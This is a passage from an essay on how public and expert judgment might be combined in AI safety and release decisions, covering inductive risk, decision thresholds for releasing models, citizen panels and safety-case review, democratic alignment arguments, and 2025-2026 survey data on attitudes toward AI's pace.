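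Another complaint is that governments can ignore the results. The Danish Board responded by holding its first conference when Parliament was about to debate the subject, and ECAST delivered its findings before NASA chose a mission. Others defend panels as a complement to expert analysis, including Sclove (2010), whose *Reinventing Technology Assessment* proposed reviving technology assessment in the United States with citizen participation.

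Citizen panels find it somewhat hard to gain influence without coming under a sponsor's control, because the organization making the decision usually also sets the question. NASA could use its participants' answer partly because it had asked them to choose between two missions it was already considering. The participants in the 2008 forum had more freedom to raise their own concerns, but nobody was waiting for their report.

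## Dividing safety decisions between the public and experts

Experts can know far more than the public about a danger and still have no special authority to decide how much evidence of safety is enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued this in 1953. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. He wrote that we should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

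Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) extended Rudner's argument to the whole research process, including how scientists choose methods and classify data.

### How the cost of a mistake changes a release rule

A company deciding whether to release a model can make two mistakes. It can release a dangerous model (a missed danger) or hold back a safe one (a false alarm). Suppose a missed danger is k times as bad as a false alarm, and testers put the chance that the model is dangerous at p. The company should hold the model back if

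p × k > 1 − p, or equivalently p > 1 / (k + 1)

If releasing a dangerous model is 10 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the company should hold back any model with more than about a 9 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the limit falls to about 0.1 percent.

In an earlier example, one model in ten was dangerous and each safety test gave the right result 90 percent of the time. If the tests' errors are independent, the two weights lead to different decisions:

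| Tests passed | Chance that the model is dangerous | Missed danger 10 times as bad | Missed danger 1,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | Hold | Hold |
| One | 1.2% | Release | Hold |
| Two | 0.14% | Release | Hold |
| Three | 0.015% | Release | Release |

Two teams could agree on every probability in this table and still disagree about releasing a model that had passed two tests. If one failed test is enough to hold a model back, the stricter rule of requiring three tests instead of one also raises the share of safe models delayed from 10 percent to 27 percent. A virologist's training doesn't help decide whether 10 or 1,000 is the right weight.

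The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists don't need to choose a weight, because they can report the probability and leave the decision to somebody else. This would work in the example, where testers could report 1.2 percent and let the public choose the weight.

Douglas answers that scientists make choices that affect the probability long before they report it. She describes a 1978 study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers at least three times and counted different numbers of tumors. In 1990, seven pathologists reviewed the slides at the paper industry's request, using new categories meant to make the task clearer. They still disagreed and decided by majority vote. The new count led Maine to relax its dioxin regulation.

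A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will make dioxin look safer than it is, which endangers the public, while one who calls them all cancerous may impose needless costs on industry. Hiding which rats received dioxin would normally reduce this problem, but the livers of rats on the higher doses were visibly poisoned.

AI testers face similar choices. Suppose a model gives 100 answers about virology, of which four are clearly dangerous and 12 are borderline. Testers could report a rate of 4 percent or 16 percent. Publishing both figures would be better, but an evaluation with ten such choices would have 1,024 combinations. Somebody has to adopt a general policy, such as counting borderline answers as dangerous, and the public could reasonably have a say in it. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise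 policymakers, partly because of the form in which they have to report their results. A tester who must say whether a model is above or below a threshold has to resolve some of the uncertainty themselves.

Public opinion still isn't evidence about the model. Douglas accepts that value judgments can't support or undermine a factual claim, but they can give people a good reason to ask for a third test.

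### Who should judge the technical questions

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans worried about giving the public too large a role in technical judgments. They agreed with their colleagues that certified experts should not be the only ones to make decisions involving science, since the public may reject decisions made that way. But their colleagues had not explained where participation in technical judgments should stop, which Collins and Evans called the problem of extension.

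They would separate technical questions from political ones. Everyone has political rights, but only people with relevant specialist knowledge, with or without a degree, should judge the technical questions. The Cumbrian farmers would therefore count as experts on how hill sheep behave behind fences, while a physicist who had never worked on the subject would count as an ordinary citizen. Similarly, a famous computer scientist has no special authority on growing viruses.

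Collins and Evans also argue that people further from a scientific dispute often become certain before the scientists involved in it. Those scientists keep hearing counterarguments, while people further away rely on journals, colleagues and the media, which simplify the dispute. A survey that gave more weight to confident respondents could therefore favor people who knew less about the remaining doubts.

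Wynne (2008) replied that Collins and Evans, among others, had misunderstood his work. He asks whether such disputes are about expertise or about the public's own concerns and meanings. This is a serious objection, because if people are angry that a company exposed them to a risk without asking, sorting them by their knowledge of virology doesn't address their complaint.

Choosing the relevant experts is also difficult. A review in American Scientist argues that Collins and Evans's scheme makes sense when one specialty is clearly relevant, but works less well when several compete. In a lawsuit against the drug company Merrell Dow, for example, judges had to decide whether to consider epidemiology, animal experiments, chemistry and combined analyses of earlier studies. A decision to release an AI model can involve virologists, security researchers and machine-learning engineers, and whoever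 invites them can influence the answer. Collins and Evans are probably right about narrow questions, such as whether a laboratory protocol would work, but they are less helpful in deciding which of those questions should determine the release.

### Four ways to share a decision

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) describes several ways to combine public and expert judgment. The public could decide some cases and experts others, or each could handle different steps of the same case. They could also share a step, for example by having the public list the reasons that matter and experts add missing ones or veto some.

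The table compares four arrangements. The first is an established approach to regulation, while the others are possible designs for AI:

| Arrangement | Who asks the questions | Who measures | Who decides | Who can veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic-deliberative process | A public agency and the people affected | Scientists | The agency | Courts, if the agency breaks the law |
| Public risk limit | A citizens' assembly, with a legislature's approval | Testers independent of the developer | A regulator applying the limit | The regulator, if the risk is too high |
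| Citizen review of a safety case | A regulator and the citizen panel | The developer, checked by independent experts | The developer, once both groups approve | The experts and the panel, separately |
| Graded transfer of authority | The company at first, a public body later | Specialists throughout | The company at first, the public body later | The company at first, a safety regulator later |

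The analytic-deliberative process comes from *Understanding Risk*, which the US National Research Council published in 1996. Agencies had often left public discussion until after scientists had finished their analysis. The council recommended involving affected people from the start, so that they could help define the problem and scientists could study what those people needed to know. Analysis and discussion would then alternate, with each guiding the other.

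Negotiations over American drinking water show that this approach can produce agreement but can also take years. Chlorine kills germs but also forms chemicals that may cause cancer, so reducing one danger can increase the other. In 1992 and 1993, the Environmental Protection Agency negotiated with water companies, health officials and environmental groups. They agreed on initial limits and on collecting much more data before setting stricter ones. But the agency didn't issue the final version of the initial limits until December 1998, whereas AI companies now release major models every few months. Well-funded groups can also dominate long negotiations, and an agency can consult people and then ignore their views.

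A public risk limit would be faster to apply once it existed. Suppose a citizens' assembly accepts a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an AI-assisted epidemic. Independent testers estimate each model's risk, and the regulator blocks any model that exceeds the limit. Twenty models could each meet the limit while together creating about a one-in-500 annual chance of an epidemic, so the assembly should probably limit the whole industry's combined risk.

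Measuring the risk is a harder problem. According to Douglas, US regulators accepted a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million from chemicals that damage DNA. A study with 50 rats at each dose can't detect even a 1 percent increase in cancer, so scientists have to extrapolate from higher doses, and their choice of method can determine whether a chemical meets the limit. Estimates for AI would be at least as uncertain. If testers estimated a model's risk at between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, the model would meet the assembly's limit at the low end and exceed it tenfold at the high end. The assembly would therefore have to decide how sure it wanted to be that a model met the limit, as well as how much risk to accept.

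In the third arrangement, citizens review a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer writes it, independent experts look for errors, and a citizen panel hears from both. As with South Korea's reactors, the panel can stop a model the experts approved but can't release one they rejected.

Suppose the experts wrongly approve 10 of every 100 dangerous models, and the panel then rejects three of those ten, leaving seven that get through. But if the panel also rejects one in five safe models, the public loses the benefits of those models for as long as the rejection lasts. Whether the panel's review is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to approve a dangerous model than to reject a safe one.

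Citizens can ask useful questions about a safety case without checking the biology, such as what would happen if someone switched off the filters by mistake, but a persuasive developer might win them over with a weak argument. The developer may also withhold commercial secrets, and a randomly selected panel should not be shown how to make a weapon. Independent experts would have to see the missing evidence and tell the panel whether it weakened the case. Reviewing every new model would take the panel too long, so it might do better to review the general argument once a year and let experts check whether each model fits it.

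The fourth arrangement lets the public's authority grow. Democracy Levels, a framework developed by Aviv Ovadya and his colleagues, describes steps between a company that makes every decision alone and a democratic process with real authority over those decisions. A company could begin by asking a citizens' assembly for advice on how frankly its model should discuss medicine. If that worked well, the company could make the assembly's decisions on that subject binding, then let the assembly set rules for giving laboratories access to detailed virology information.

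Transferring authority to the public in steps lets everyone learn from mistakes while the stakes are fairly low. The main weakness is that the company controls the early steps and may never move beyond them. It could let the public decide how a chatbot talks while keeping every decision about release, or take back authority as soon as a decision became expensive. A public timetable and a binding contract would help. Even at the highest level of public authority, the public and experts should share some decisions, because an assembly that has handled medical advice well for five years has not learned to measure a model's ability to design viruses.

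### Does majority approval make a rule right?

One of the two main kinds of argument for democratic alignment, in which the people affected by an AI decide what it should do, is that it leads to better results. Steingrüber and Baum find it plausible that experts have biases that disadvantage some groups, and that those groups would protect their own interests if they had a say. But people sometimes vote against their interests. Some supporters also appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that there is a correct answer to find. That assumption is in tension with another common reason for consulting everyone, that we aren't sure moral questions have a single correct answer.

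The other argument is about legitimacy. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its developer disapproves, the developer is restricting its users based on values they may not share. Steingrüber and Baum argue that this is coercion only if the users can't easily buy meat another way. Having several AIs with different values would therefore solve much of the problem without a vote.

Users who dislike a shopping assistant can switch to another chatbot, but switching doesn't protect anyone from an epidemic. The argument from coercion is therefore strongest for decisions about building and releasing dangerous models, which affect people who never agreed to take part, and weaker for defaults that users can change in a minute.

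Even there, a vote can't supply all the justification, because somebody has to choose who votes and how to count the votes, and people can reasonably reject those choices. Steingrüber and Baum also worry that a diverse public might agree on too little to regulate an AI, and that adding anything more would again impose values on people who reject them. They conclude that experts and the public may each be inadequate alone, and favor combining them in at least some cases, along with safeguards against AI monopolies.

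In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) go further and call the public's combined preferences the wrong target. They want developers to train AI to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever the majority prefers. In a place where bribery is normal, for example, a model that matched local preferences might help people pay bribes. Cultures and individuals could still choose among the many options within those limits.

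Kazeev and Phan are right that popularity doesn't make a norm correct. If 95 percent of people approved a release whose danger fell mostly on people with weak immune systems, the minority would still have a strong complaint. But someone still has to decide how strict fixed limits should be. Kazeev and Phan concede that developers can't enforce honesty absolutely, because users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for requesting a sales pitch. They also defend their limits as what people would want on reflection. That is partly a claim about people's preferences, which a developer could check by asking them.

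Whether a decision is right is a separate question from whether someone had the authority to make it. A jury can convict an innocent person after a fair trial, and the verdict is wrong even though it is binding until a court overturns it. Similarly, a fair public vote could authorize a company to take a risk without showing that the risk was small or wise to take.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests a sensible order for handling hard cases. A system should first apply firm limits on matters such as safety and privacy. If important facts are missing, it should ask for them, decline to answer or refer the case to someone else. If people still disagree about values, the case may then call for a participatory decision. For the virologist, the model would first check whether the request crossed an absolute limit, then whether the person worked at a known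 laboratory. A citizens' assembly could decide the general policy for the remaining cases. This leaves the public fewer questions to decide, but someone still has to set the firm limits, which are the most important part of the policy.

### Who decides what to ask

AI companies have mostly consulted people about how their products should behave. Neither OpenAI's survey nor Meta's forums let the public decide whether to build or release a model. A company can follow every recommendation it receives without consulting the public on the most important decisions.

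In a late September 2026 survey of 2,140 American adults, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The share who said "too fast" was 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans. About eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while just under half said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). President Trump has opposed a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage.

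Support for slowing down depends on the question. When Anthropic asked Americans in a large survey in late 2025 which actions would best ensure that AI served humanity, 27 percent put slowing development among their top three. Making companies legally liable for harm (47 percent) and putting safety before growth (44 percent) were more popular. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because someone can think AI is moving too fast and still believe liability is the better remedy. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

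*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly selected people and finds more negative than positive views of AI in every one. In one survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent more excited than concerned. Roser also cites a September poll in which 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These results are good reasons to put the pace of AI development on the agenda, but they don't show how long a delay people would accept or what they would give up for it.

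The issue may also matter less to voters than these figures suggest. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. Half said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last among 13 issues they cared about. Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had opposed, launched the new organization that commissioned the poll.

In Anthropic's survey, the heaviest AI users were much less likely than everyone else to favor slowing or stopping development, but about as likely to support government involvement (74 percent, compared with 71 percent). A company that asked only its most active users about the pace of AI would therefore underestimate support for slowing down.

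A better survey would offer specific choices. It could ask whether people would delay a model for six months to allow another round of safety tests, if that delayed its medical benefits by just as long. The options should include never releasing the model. Citizens should be able to add questions, and someone other than the company should write the final list. Even then, a company can promise only to slow itself down. If its competitors carried on, the public would get much less than it had asked for, so decisions about the overall pace of AI need government involvement.

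### If people would rather delegate

In Anthropic's survey, 43 percent of Americans said they trusted independent experts to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Only 15 percent said they trusted AI companies to do so, while 20 percent trusted the federal government and 20 percent trusted international bodies. The public apparently trusts independent experts more than companies like Altman's, although he wanted to rely less on small groups of experts.

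If Altman surveyed everyone about who should judge the dangers of AI, many might choose independent experts. Following the public's wishes would then mean leaving much of the safety work to them. Similarly, a patient can decide which risks are worth taking and still want a surgeon to perform the operation.

The survey doesn't show that most people want experts to make every decision. Only 43 percent trust experts to make decisions, and trusting them doesn't mean wanting them to make all of them. Gold reports that voters of both parties thought the American public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI, but this doesn't show how voters would choose between the public and independent experts. Many people may want specialists to run the tests and elected representatives to set the limits, and pollsters could easily ask them.

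It is also important that the experts be independent, because respondents may not have had in mind someone whose salary, access to models or permission to publish depends on a developer. A legislature could appoint a testing board for fixed terms, fund it through a levy on all developers, and give it a legal right to examine their models. Anthropic, itself a developer, has proposed mandatory independent testing and government power to block or recall dangerous AI systems.

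The public could even let such a board decide how much evidence is enough, as long as the public could later withdraw that authority. The board should then publish how much worse it considers a missed danger than a false alarm. Most people can't check an estimate of a model's ability to help make a virus, but if the board treats a missed danger as 10 times worse than a false alarm, they can say they would have chosen 1,000 times.
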